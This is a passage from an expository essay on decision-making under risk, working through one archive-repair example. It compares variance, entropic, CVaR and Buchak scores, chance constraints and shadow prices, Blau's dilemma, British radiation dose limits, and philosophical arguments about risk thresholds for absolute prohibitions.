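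The harder objection concerns decisions made in stages. Suppose a repair would either gain 100 or lose 100, and waiting scores 0. A free test comes out favourable one time in five. The repair succeeds with probability 0.75 after a favourable result and 0.5 after an unfavourable one. An arbiter who squares probabilities would go ahead after a favourable result, for a score of −100 + 0.75² × 200, or 12.5, and would otherwise wait. Before the test, however, this plan has a 0.05 chance of losing 100 and a 0.15 chance of gaining 100. Its score is −100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.15² × 100, or −7.5, which is worse than waiting without the test. The arbiter would therefore refuse free information, and Good's theorem shows that anyone who maximises expected utility would not.

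Buchak accepts this consequence. A test can mislead, and someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes has reason to give extra weight to being misled. This reply is coherent, but it has a serious drawback for an arbiter who can usually investigate before acting. It is most convincing when the choice is final and there is nothing left to learn. Tail measures also cause problems when decisions are made in sequence, since an arbiter who ranks plans by CVaR may later want to abandon the plan that ranked first.

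Buchak's rule also doesn't help with tiny probabilities of vast harm. Baker points out that a large enough stake still dominates the calculation unless the risk function reduces small probabilities to zero, which brings back the problems of ignoring them. Squaring makes the problem worse for losses. The one-in-a-billion story about repair D, which added 1,000 to its expected loss, would now add almost 2,000.

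### Coherent measures of risk

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that any measure of risk should have, and calls a measure with all four *coherent*. Risk here is the score with its sign reversed, so a high score means low risk.

*Monotonicity* requires that a proposal is no riskier than another if it does at least as well in every case. *Cash invariance* requires that adding a guaranteed amount of money to a proposal reduces its risk by that amount. *Positive homogeneity* requires that doubling every gain and loss doubles the risk. *Subadditivity* requires that the risk of two proposals together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

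| Score | Monotone | Cash-invariant | Homogeneous | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | no | yes | no | no |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no |
| Value at risk | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Buchak, squared probabilities and linear utility | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Value at risk is not subadditive, because the figure for two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate figures. Suppose an owner has two archives and carries out repair B on each, with independent risks. Each repair has a 3% chance of losing its archive, which is below the 5% cut-off, so neither needs capital on its own. The chance of losing at least one archive is 1 − 0.97², or 0.059, which is above the cut-off, so the pair needs 840 units. The CVaR of the pair, as a loss, is 858, which is less than twice the 520 for a single repair.

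Homogeneity is more doubtful, and Föllmer and Weber question it because it requires an acceptable position to remain acceptable at any scale. Multiplying every figure in the archive table by a thousand would not change the order under CVaR or Buchak's rule with linear utility, but it would make waiting the best option under the entropic score with a fixed γ. An owner who would be ruined by a large enough loss may well prefer the entropic score for this reason. The entropic score still meets the weaker requirement of *convexity*, which is that a mix of two proposals is no riskier than the weighted average of their risks.

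Failing monotonicity is much harder to defend. Suppose another engineer offers repair F, which has a nine in ten chance of doing nothing and a one in ten chance of restoring records worth 2,000. Its mean is 200 and its variance is 360,000, so with λ at 0.001 it scores −160. Waiting scores 0, so the arbiter would rather wait, although F can never turn out worse than waiting and may turn out much better. The entropic score for F, with γ at 0.001, is 90, and Buchak's rule gives it 20, so both rank F above waiting.

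The same thing can happen with losses. With λ at 0.002, a repair with no benefit that was certain to destroy the archive would score −1,000. The same repair with a 90% chance of destroying it would score lower, at −1,080, because only the uncertain outcome is penalised for variance.

*Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) recounts how the insurance theorist Karl Borch concluded that a rational investor's preferences cannot depend on mean and spread alone. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes that subtracting the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, does not help either. F's standard deviation is 600, so subtracting even half of it from the mean leaves −100. In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009) call the variance score "not economically meaningful" where monotonicity fails. They replace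 it with the closest score that is monotone everywhere and matches the original wherever the original is monotone. The variance score causes no such trouble for the five options in the archive table with λ at 0.001, but an arbiter who also receives proposals like F should not use it to rank them.

### Setting the aversion and measuring the tail

A λ of 0.001 is meaningless without units. If the owners restated the table in hours, at ten hours to the unit, every gain and loss would be ten times larger and every variance a hundred times larger. With λ still at 0.001, D would replace C as the best repair. To keep the same preferences, the owners would have to reduce λ to 0.0001. The entropic γ also depends on the units, so an arbiter cannot safely copy either figure from another organisation.

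A better way to set γ is to ask the arbiter about simple gambles. An arbiter who values a coin toss between 1,000 and nothing the same as a certain 380 has a γ of 0.001, and one who values it the same as a certain 283 has a γ of 0.002. Few people could say confidently which amount describes them, yet C ranks first when γ is 0.001 and D ranks first when it is 0.002. The share of worst cases used in CVaR has no unit and is easier to explain, but 5% is still a convention. If the share is 10% instead, D's CVaR rises from −10 to 10 and D beats waiting.

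Tail scores also depend on the cases with the fewest records. Suppose the engineers have records of 1,000 repairs like D, each with a true 0.002 risk of destroying the data. Such a set would contain two losses on average, but about one set in seven would contain none, and D's estimated CVaR would then be 30. Four or more losses are about equally likely, and with four the estimate would be −50. The estimated expected value would fall only from 30 to 26 between the same two cases, because CVaR divides by 0.05, which multiplies the sampling error by 20.

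Föllmer and Weber explain that this sensitivity is deliberate, since a measure of tail risk should respond to the tail. Statisticians who want an estimate that a few extreme records cannot distort would have to return to value at risk, which is stable because it ignores the largest losses.

### When the stated risk is half the true one

Suppose every engineer has stated half the true risk, so that the true probability of losing the archive is 0.06 for B, 0.024 for C and 0.004 for D. Each cell below gives the score on the stated figures, then on the true ones. Value at risk has its sign reversed, so that higher is better.

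| Score | B | C | D | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50 → 20 | 48 → 36 | 28 → 26 | B → C |
| Variance penalty at 0.001, or Buchak | 20.9 → −36.4 | 36.1 → 12.6 | 26.0 → 22.0 | C → D |
| Entropic, γ = 0.001 | 29.7 → −18.1 | 39.6 → 19.6 | 26.6 → 23.2 | C → D |
| Value at risk, 5% | 80 → −920 | 60 → 60 | 30 → 30 | B → C |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −520 → −920 | −180 → −420 | −10 → −50 | wait → wait |

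Value at risk does not change for C or D but falls by 1,000 for B, which crosses the 5% cut-off. D's CVaR falls by 40 while its expected value falls by only two, but waiting remains the best option. A's CVaR stays at −900 because its stated risk was already above 5%.

Using the engineers' figures, an arbiter who applied the variance penalty, Buchak's rule or the entropic score at 0.001 would have chosen C, which has the highest expected value on the true figures. The arbiter's caution compensated for the engineers' optimism, because counting a small expected loss about twice has nearly the same effect as doubling its probability. But the arbiter wanted to be cautious even when the figures were accurate, and would have chosen D with the true ones.

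The compensation depends on the engineers all making the same mistake. Suppose instead that the original table is correct, except that B's engineer reports 0.015 when the true risk is 0.03. B then scores 50.2 under the variance penalty or Buchak's rule and 54.6 under the entropic score at 0.001, both well ahead of C. This one error leads the arbiter to choose B, the kind of gamble it adopted these scores to avoid.

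## Maximising benefit within a limit on risk

Constrained optimisation starts from a limit on risk, such as at most one chance in a hundred of losing the archive, so the owners don't have to agree on what the archive is worth. Many owners could state such a limit even though few could say whether their aversion to risk is 0.001 or 0.002.

Organisations that answer for rare disasters often work this way. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, list typical limits. Engineers keep the failure probability of critical structures below one in 10,000, grid operators aim for about the same chance of falling short of demand, and financial institutions keep default rates below one in 1,000. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, argue that an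 operator can state the probability of an overrun in advance and be held to it. An auditor can check such a limit by counting overruns, but has no comparable record for checking a λ of 0.001.

The tighter the limit on risk, the more repairs an auditor has to count to check that it is met. To be 95% confident that a risk is below one in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 comparable repairs without a failure, and for one in 10,000 the number is about 30,000.

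A limit also helps when the loss would fall on someone other than the decision-maker. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020) note in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* that the manager of a structure may accept more risk than society would, perhaps by leaving out losses to other people. A building code that closes a structure when its probability of failure is too high protects the public however much weight the manager gives those losses.

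### Four ways to state the limit

A limit on *expected harm* caps the average harm. It is usually applied in a *constrained Markov decision process*, a model of a chain of decisions. In each state the arbiter picks an action, which earns a reward, causes some harm and determines the odds of each possible next state. The arbiter maximises the average total reward while keeping the average total harm within a limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on these models is a classic, according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

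A *chance constraint* caps the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced the idea for planning over time, with an industrial example. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes it as a compromise, because requiring a plan to work in every possible case may cost too much or be impossible.

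A *CVaR constraint* caps the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. A *safety margin* requires the expected harm plus some number of standard deviations to stay within the limit.

The archive table cannot show how these differ, because every loss in it is the same size. Suppose instead that a repair could destroy part of the archive, and that the owners could rebuild up to 100 records from paper copies.

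| Repair | Records destroyed | Average | Probability of more than 100 | Average of worst 5% | Average plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 for certain | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Q | 120 with probability 0.5 | 60 | 0.5 | 120 | 180 |
| R | 200 with probability 0.04 | 8 | 0.04 | 160 | 86 |
| S | 2,000 with probability 0.04 | 80 | 0.04 | 1,600 | 864 |

All four repairs meet a limit of 100 on expected harm, although Q has a 50% chance of destroying more than the owners can rebuild. A chance constraint of 5% excludes Q but allows R and S, even though S could destroy ten times as many records as R. Only P meets a CVaR limit of 100. The safety margin allows P and R.

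The limit on expected harm is the easiest to calculate for a plan with several stages, because the expected harm at each stage can simply be added together. The probability of an overrun can't be calculated this way, as Kim and Jang show with two plans that each treat a patient at each of two stages with probability one half. One plan uses a single coin toss for both stages, and the other uses a separate toss for each. Both plans average one treatment, and they look identical at any single stage. But the plan with one toss gives two treatments half the time, while the plan with separate tosses does so only a quarter of the time. Over ten stages, the chance of ten treatments is still one half with a single toss but about one in a thousand with separate tosses. An arbiter who wants a chance constraint therefore has to assess each plan as a whole. In Kim and Jang's experiments, the chance constraint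 kept plans within budget where a limit on the average let them overrun.

### Why a CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint

Allowing at most a 5% chance of destroying more than 100 records is the same as limiting value at risk, the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, to 100 records. CVaR is the average loss in those cases, so it cannot be smaller than the value at risk. A proposal whose CVaR is within 100 records therefore also meets the chance constraint, but a proposal can meet the chance constraint and still exceed the CVaR limit. R destroys nothing in 96% of cases, so its value at risk is zero, yet its CVaR is 160.

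Nemirovski and Shapiro reach the same result in a different way. To calculate the probability of a breach, the arbiter scores each case 0 if it is within the limit and 1 if it is over, then takes the average. The jump from 0 to 1 makes it very hard to find the best plan when there is a continuous range of plans to choose from. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the jump with a smooth or sloping curve that never falls below the original score, so the average may overstate the probability of a breach but never understate it. The tightest convex curve of this kind is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line, and it gives exactly the CVaR constraint.

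The straight line keeps rising as the overrun grows, so a CVaR limit responds to the size of a breach as well as its frequency. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming*, point out that multiplying the overrun in one scenario by any positive number leaves a chance constraint unchanged but can alter the CVaR version. They treat this as a defect because they want to approximate the chance constraint and find the CVaR version often too conservative. Someone worried about S's 2,000 records would see this sensitivity to size as the reason to use CVaR.

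For the original archive, the chance constraint is already enough because every loss is total. An arbiter with five proposals also doesn't need an approximation, since checking five probabilities is quick.

A safety margin is older and simpler, but harder to interpret. If harm follows a bell curve, a margin of two standard deviations leaves about a 2.3% chance of a breach. If nobody knows the shape of the distribution, the chance could be as high as 20%, and guaranteeing that it is no more than 5% takes a margin of about 4.4 standard deviations. Kim and Jang object that a margin of one standard deviation corresponds to no stated tolerance for a breach, so the arbiter loses the main advantage of having a limit.

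Under some conditions, a better margin can be calculated. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, looked for cases where a chance constraint reduces to a formula with no random terms. Nemirovski and Shapiro give a bound for harm that is a sum of independent errors, each with an average of zero and a known maximum size. If the margin is Ω times the square root of the sum of the squared maximum sizes, the probability of a breach is at most e^(−Ω²/2), so an Ω of 2.45 is enough for 5%. The bound requires the errors to be independent, so it would not apply to disks that share a faulty power supply.

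### The price that a limit implies

Suppose the owners limit the average probability of losing the archive to 0.01. The arbiter may use a random draw to decide between repairs, so a policy assigns a probability to each repair. The probability of losing the archive is 0.08 under repair A, 0.03 under B, 0.012 under C and 0.002 under D. The average of these four numbers, weighted by the policy's probabilities, must be no greater than 0.01.

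A *Lagrange multiplier* replaces the limit with a penalty for risk. The arbiter multiplies each repair's probability of loss by the multiplier, subtracts the result from the repair's benefit, and picks the repair with the most benefit left. It adjusts the multiplier until the policy just meets the limit.

The charge works like the archive's value in an expected-value calculation, so the best repair changes at the same figures. At a charge of 2,000 the best repair is C, whose risk is slightly over the limit. At 4,000 it is D, whose risk leaves most of the limit unused. The switch comes at 3,000, where both are worth 24 (60 − 36 for C and 30 − 6 for D).

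Since C and D tie at that weight on risk, the arbiter can choose between them at random, with any probabilities, and get the same average score. Choosing C with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.2 gives an average risk of 0.8 × 0.012 + 0.2 × 0.002, which is exactly 0.01. The average benefit is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30, or 54.

No other policy within the limit does better. Subtracting 3,000 times a repair's risk from its benefit leaves at most 24 units, so the benefit of any policy is at most 24 plus 3,000 times its risk. With the risk capped at 0.01, the benefit is at most 54 units.

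The 3,000 is the *shadow price* of the limit, the benefit the arbiter gives up for each unit of risk avoided. If the owners relaxed the limit from 0.010 to 0.011, the arbiter could choose C with probability 0.9 and the benefit would rise by three units, to 57. The shadow price changes with the limit.

| Limit on the average probability of loss | Best policy | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.002 | mix of waiting and D | 15,000 |
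| between 0.002 and 0.012 | mix of D and C | 3,000 |
| between 0.012 and 0.03 | mix of C and B | about 1,111 |
| between 0.03 and 0.08 | mix of B and A | 400 |
| above 0.08 | A | 0 |

The owners have therefore still put a value on the archive. By setting the limit at 0.01, they have made the arbiter act as if the archive were worth 3,000, although the table values it at 1,000. At 1,000, the mix of C and D has an expected value of 44, compared with 50 for B. The shadow price reveals this mismatch, so the owners can ask whether the limit is too strict or they value the archive at more than they wrote down.

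The shadow price also depends on which other proposals are available. Without C, the best policy within the same limit would mix B and D, and the shadow price would fall to about 1,786. An organisation that applied one limit everywhere could therefore give up 3,000 units of benefit to avoid one unit of risk in one department while refusing to give up 2,000 in another. It could get more benefit from the same expected number of losses by moving some of the permitted risk between departments. A uniform limit does give every archive's owner the same protection, which is a good reason to keep it if the archives belong to different people but a weak one if they all belong to the same person.

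### Drawing lots over an irreversible act

In the best policy for a limit of 0.01, the arbiter usually carries out C, whose risk exceeds 0.01. A chain of decisions always has a best policy without random draws when there is no limit on risk, but under a limit, a random draw may be needed to use up exactly the permitted risk.

The best policy may need only a little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages in a common class of finite models, an arbiter with K limits needs to randomise in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* similarly proves that, for discounted totals, an optimal policy needs at most one extra action for each limit. The archive has one limit and one state, so the best policy mixes two repairs instead of using one.

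For an owner with a thousand similar archives, the mix is acceptable. The engineers carry out C on 800 and D on 200, and can expect to lose about ten, the one in a hundred that the owner agreed to. They don't need a draw, except perhaps to decide fairly which archives get the riskier repair.

Once the arbiter draws a number for a single archive, the risk is either 0.012 or 0.002. If the draw selects C, the arbiter is about to take a risk that the owners would have rejected if someone had proposed it on its own. The case is more extreme if only A and waiting are available. The best policy is then to carry out A one time in eight, which keeps the average risk at 0.01, but whenever the draw selects A, the archive faces an 8% chance of destruction.

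The draw's probabilities differ from the 0.012 for C, even though both disappear once the outcome is known. The arbiter sees the result of the draw while there is still time to stop, whereas nobody learns whether C will destroy the archive until it is too late. An arbiter who dislikes the result can also draw again, and an auditor looking at one repair can't tell. And if the owners really valued the archive at 3,000, C and D would be equally good and the draw would gain them nothing.

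For one irreversible act, these objections seem stronger than the case for the draw. The simplest alternative is to apply the limit to the action actually taken. The arbiter then chooses D for a benefit of 30, so the owners give up 24 units to be sure that no repair exceeds the limit of 0.01. If the equipment allows it, the engineers can mix the actions instead of drawing lots, for example by using a gentler version of C.

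### Blau's dilemma

Under a chance constraint, which is a limit on probability, information can have a negative value, and perfect information can be worth even less than a partial sample. R. A. Blau described this in 1974 in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*.

Suppose the limit is 0.02 and applies to the repair actually taken. The arbiter chooses C, because B's risk is too high, and expects a benefit of 60. Someone then offers a free test that reveals for certain whether C would destroy the archive. There is a 0.988 probability that the test shows C is safe, in which case the arbiter carries it out, and a 0.012 probability that it shows C would destroy the archive, in which case the arbiter falls back on D. The expected benefit with the test is 0.988 × 60 + 0.012 × 30, or 59.64. Because this is less than 60, an arbiter who maximises benefit within the limit would decline the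 test, although it removes about 12 units of expected loss.

A worse test reduces the expected benefit less. If the test detects only half of the fatal cases and never gives a false alarm, the arbiter falls back on D with probability 0.006. C's risk after a clear result is about 0.006, well within the limit, so the expected benefit is 59.82. The partial test therefore lowers the expected benefit by 0.18 units and the perfect test by 0.36, the same order that Blau found.

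Good's proof that free information cannot hurt does not apply here, because the arbiter can no longer ignore a bad result. A bad result raises C's risk to 1, so the limit excludes C. The test's calculated value also omits the benefit of saving the archive, because the benefit column leaves out the archive's loss and a risk of 0.012 meets the limit just as a risk of zero does.

The owners could remove the paradox by applying the limit to the whole plan, judged before the test. Information would then never lower the benefit, because the arbiter could ignore the result. But this would create a much worse problem, because the arbiter would do better to carry out C even after learning that it will destroy the archive. That plan has a total risk of 0.012 and a benefit of 60.

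In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), Charnes and Cooper disputed that the results amounted to a dilemma. They also complained that Blau had raised broad objections about Bayesian and classical statistics without working out how they applied to chance constraints. The dispute continued in 1981, when Hogan, Morris and Thompson, in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance constraints with a method that includes the cost of later corrections, and called chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper answered that the critics had made an error in analysing their own artificial example. The critics replied in 1984, in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, that the alleged error was tangential to their argument.

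Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by giving the arbiter a utility function, and it does disappear in that version. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* objects that this is a different problem from the one with the chance constraint, so Blau's example stands. The objection looks right, because changing the arbiter's aims until the paradox goes away gives a reason to use different aims but doesn't show that the original ones are free of it. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), Nau used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information in terms of chance constraints.

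Pozzi and colleagues give a modern version in which the arbiter does count the loss. A manager would lose three times the cost of a repair if a structure failed, so without regulation would repair it only when the probability of failure exceeded one third. Regulations require a repair above 0.1. At that threshold, the manager's expected cost jumps from 0.3 repair costs, the expected loss from doing nothing, to the full cost of a repair. An almost worthless inspection is about equally likely to push the estimate slightly up or slightly down, so a manager just below the threshold would pay up to 0.35 repair costs to avoid it, and one just above would pay as much to have it done. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends the analysis to sequences of decisions.

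Real managers sometimes behave this way. Pozzi and colleagues cite Steve Rayner's description of a clean-up project whose managers took few field samples to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

Their remedy is to change the manager's costs. In their example, society values a failure at ten times the cost of a repair, which gives the threshold of 0.1. A penalty of about four times the repair cost for each failure, with a 30% subsidy for repairs, leads the manager to repair voluntarily above that threshold. Free information then never has a negative value. However, the regulator must know the price of a failure, and avoiding the need to set that price was one of the main reasons for having a limit.

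Assigning a value to the archive while keeping the limit does not ensure that the arbiter will run a free test. Suppose the arbiter maximises expected value, with the archive valued at 1,000, among repairs with a risk of at most 0.02. C is best at 48. A free test will change C's estimated risk to either 0.003 or 0.021, with equal probability. At 0.003, C is worth 57. At 0.021, C would still be worth 39, but it exceeds the limit, so the arbiter has to choose D at 28. The average is 42.5, so running the test lowers the expected value by 5.5 units. Owners who want a hard limit should probably also require the arbiter to run inexpensive tests, instead of leaving that choice to its calculation.

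### When nothing meets the limit

If waiting has no risk, it meets any limit and the arbiter always has a permitted choice. But the disks are failing. Suppose waiting has a 0.02 chance of losing the archive, the risks in the table cover everything that could go wrong with each repair, and the owners set the limit at 0.001. The risk of waiting is then twenty times the limit, and the risk of D, the safest repair, is twice the limit, so the arbiter has no permitted choice.

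In such a case, Kim and Jang's procedure reports that no candidate is feasible. That is accurate, but if the arbiter therefore does nothing, the archive faces ten times the risk of repair D. No finite penalty on risk helps either, because no policy has an average risk below 0.002.

The owners therefore need a second rule, which they should write in advance. The obvious one is to take the option with the lowest risk, which here is D. They could instead limit only the risk that a repair adds to the default. With a limit of 0.001 on added risk, C and D would both pass, since C reduces the default risk by 0.008 and D reduces it by 0.018. The arbiter would then choose C for its larger benefit and accept six times the risk of D. This rule suits owners who mainly want to avoid making things worse, but not those who want the archive to survive above all.

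### When the stated risks are too low

The optimizer's curse affects limits as well as rankings, and Kim and Jang bound how far the true probability of a breach can exceed the limit when the list of candidates is finite. If the estimated probability is within δ of the truth for every candidate, the true probability for any candidate that passes is at most the limit plus δ. They calculated δ for a trial of a phone app meant to reduce drinking, with 349 participants and 17 candidate policies for sending notifications. At 95% confidence, δ was about 0.10, so a nominal limit of 0.20 guaranteed only that the true probability was at most about 0.30.

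The bound needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which makes it loose for small risks. For the four archive repairs, reducing δ to 0.01 would take about 25,000 independent records of each repair, and one that passed a limit of 0.01 could still have a true risk of 0.02.

More records shrink δ only if the records are sound. Suppose, as before, that every engineer has stated half the true risk. The mix of C and D that appears to have an average risk of 0.01 then has a true average risk of 0.8 × 0.024 + 0.2 × 0.004, or 0.02. This is twice the limit, although the arbiter appears to have met it exactly, and the arbiter would discover the error only by counting the archives that were lost.

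An arbiter who suspects an error of this size can halve the limit to 0.005. The best policy is then C with probability 0.3 and D with probability 0.7. If the suspicion is correct, the true risk of this policy is 0.01, as the owners wanted. The benefit falls by 15, from 54 to 39, which is the shadow price of 3,000 times the 0.005 reduction in the limit. If the engineers' figures were right, the owners have given up 15 units of benefit to avoid five units of expected loss.

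## Vetoing every proposal above a threshold of risk

With a veto threshold of 0.01, the arbiter can choose only D or waiting, and chooses D. At 0.02, C also passes, and the arbiter chooses it because its benefit is 60, compared with 30 for D. If no proposal passes, the default applies.

For one choice from a finite list, a veto is the same as a chance constraint. Both strike out the rows of the table with a probability of harm above the limit and take the best of the rest. Organisations use them differently, however. A chance constraint can cover a whole plan, so the arbiter needs every figure in the plan at once. A veto tests each proposal alone, so four inspectors in four cities could each screen one repair without knowing about the others.

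Because C exceeds the threshold on its own, the arbiter can't choose randomly between C and D to bring the average risk down to 0.01. No benefit, however large, justifies an exception. A veto always leaves some default in place, and usually nobody has checked the default's risk against the threshold.

The rule is incomplete without a definition of "best". At a threshold of 0.10, all four repairs pass. An arbiter who then ranks them by benefit picks A, and one who ranks them by expected value picks B. The ranking method therefore largely determines the choice when the veto is lenient, but has little effect when the veto is strict, because few proposals remain to be ranked.

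### The case for a fixed line

Like any limit on risk, a veto lets the owners act without agreeing on what the archive is worth. It also depends less on accurate benefit estimates. Suppose each benefit in the table could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. B's expected value could then be anything from −3 to 210, C's from 8 to 168 and D's from 8 to 88, so the ranking is of little use to the arbiter. With a veto at 0.01, D is the only repair left, and it is better than waiting throughout its range.

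This argument works only if the risk figures are more reliable than the benefit figures. That may be true of a new product with unpredictable sales, made in a factory with decades of accident records. It is probably false for the archive, because engineers see restored services every week, but few have seen enough destroyed archives to tell a risk of 0.012 from one of 0.010.

The most practical argument for a fixed risk threshold is that an outsider can check whether a decision complied with it. An inspector needs only the risk estimate and the limit, and doesn't have to know the purpose of the repair, the alternatives or how much the owners wanted it. An arbiter who maximises expected value can defend almost any choice afterwards by raising the estimate of its benefit. The inspector still has to trust the risk estimate, so regulators often turn the threshold into a limit on something they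 can measure.

### Britain's limit for radiation workers

Britain's best-known risk thresholds began with nuclear power. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its first account of tolerable risk in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, regulators sort risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable bands. The bands are meant to cover even risks that nobody can quantify. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry.

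For radiation workers, the threshold is a one in 1,000 risk of death for each year of work. Inspectors cannot observe that risk directly, so the law limits the dose instead, in millisieverts (mSv). According to King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*, the 1985 regulations set the limit at 50 mSv a year based on 1977 data, which implied that a year at that dose would eventually kill about one worker in 1,600, a risk below the threshold.

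The dose limit is now 20 mSv. According to the University of Glasgow, a worker who received that dose every year would reach an annual risk of one in 1,000 only at retirement age, and the average over a working life would be about one in 1,300. The two calculations differ slightly, but together they suggest that the estimated risk per unit of dose has roughly tripled. If so, a worker at the legal limit in the 1980s ran a risk of about one in 520, almost twice what the threshold was supposed to allow, even though accurate dose records would have shown no violation.

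The British system combines a veto with a comparison of costs and benefits. Employers may not exceed the dose limit, and below it they must still make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing further protection against its cost. According to the Glasgow account, this duty is expected to keep all but a few workers well below the maximum dose.

### When it is uncertain whether a prohibition applies

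Some people defend a veto on moral grounds by giving certain protections *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of lesser good can outweigh them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Such a principle is clear when the facts are certain, but sometimes an act only might break it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that all three natural ways for defenders to handle such cases fail.

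Refusing every act that might break the principle would rule out almost everything, because almost any act has some chance of breaking it. Huemer points out that whatever people do might break a promise they have forgotten making, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid everything. Under this rule, the engineers could not even read the archive's disks to plan a repair, because reading might destroy them.

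They could instead apply the prohibition only when the violation is certain. Hardly anything is certain, so the protection would almost never apply. An arbiter could then approve a repair with a 99% chance of destroying the archive if the benefit were large enough.

The remaining answer is to veto any proposal whose risk exceeds a threshold between zero and one. Huemer objects that two acts can each fall below the threshold while the pair exceeds it. For example, if courts convict on anything less than certainty, over enough trials they will almost surely punish someone innocent.

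Smith and Jackson (2006) had already made this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop a skier only by shooting. The marksman's moral theory calls for killing deliberate attackers but absolutely forbids killing anyone who is unaware of the danger. Suppose shooting is forbidden when the chance of killing someone unaware is above 0.10, and each skier has an independent 0.09 chance of being unaware. Shooting either skier is then allowed, but shooting both is forbidden, because the chance that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.91², or about 0.17. If one bullet could hit both skiers, the verdict would seem to depend on whether the marksman used one bullet or two.

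An arbiter who approves a single repair faces no equivalent of the second shot. The objection still matters because someone has to decide what counts as one proposal, and because risks that each fall below the threshold can add up in the same way over many decisions.

Huemer proposes giving the prohibition a large but finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, a chance p of a violation has weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. This is expected value with a large penalty for the harm. Huemer notes that it can still make rights very hard to override, and he sees no evidence that favours the absolute version. Someone who wants a veto because they think no benefit can outweigh the harm will not find this much of a compromise.

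### Deriving the threshold from stochastic dominance

Defenders of thresholds also have to explain why they set the threshold at one figure rather than another. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks how a 0.27 chance of breaking a promise could be entirely acceptable if a 0.28 chance is strictly forbidden. Tarsney then derives a threshold from a principle that few people would reject.

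One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket dominates because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, whatever they think about risk.

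Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house. The game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a real promise ranks above any amount of enjoyment, and breaking one ranks below any disappointment. The table gives the chance of reaching each level of value.

| Probability of a promise | Choice | At least 5 | At least 20 | A promise kept |
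|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | paint | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | game | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.49 | paint | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | game | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

When p is 0.50, painting is at least as good as the game in every column and better in two, so it dominates. When p is 0.49, the game has the better chance of reaching 20, and neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore 0.5. If the game has a one-in-three chance of being a disappointment, the threshold falls to 0.4, because the chance of an enjoyable game with no broken promise is then only two thirds of 1 − p, which equals p when p is 0.4.

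This answers the objection that any threshold must be arbitrary, but a threshold of 0.5 would not protect an archive, since all four repairs pass it easily. Tarsney accepts that a judge should not feel free to convict whenever the chance of innocence is 0.49, and holds that dominance sets only a minimum, to which stricter principles may be added. The simple version also sets the same threshold for a white lie as for a killing.

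The derivation has another weakness when the aim is to avoid harm. In the derivation, keeping the promise counts as an achievement greater than any enjoyment, but waiting achieves nothing comparable for the archive's owners. Waiting scores 0 whether or not the repair would have destroyed the disks, while the repair has some chance of a positive result unless its risk is 1. Waiting therefore never dominates a repair that might succeed, so the derivation no longer gives a threshold.

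In Tarsney's more powerful version, the decision-maker is also uncertain about how much value will come from elsewhere, and the threshold can be arbitrarily low. It rises when the safe option means giving up more and falls when the possible violation is more serious. The expected-value limit of b / L moves in the same directions, so this threshold is no longer the fixed line that an inspector wanted.

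Tarsney would judge the choice to shoot each skier separately and treat the single bullet as carrying out two choices, so the marksman may shoot both. But if the only way to stop either skier were to shoot both at once, there would be one choice, and it would exceed the threshold. Tarsney admits that this is hard to believe, but argues that an absolutist has to accept something at least as awkward.

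### Lexical priority without a fixed threshold

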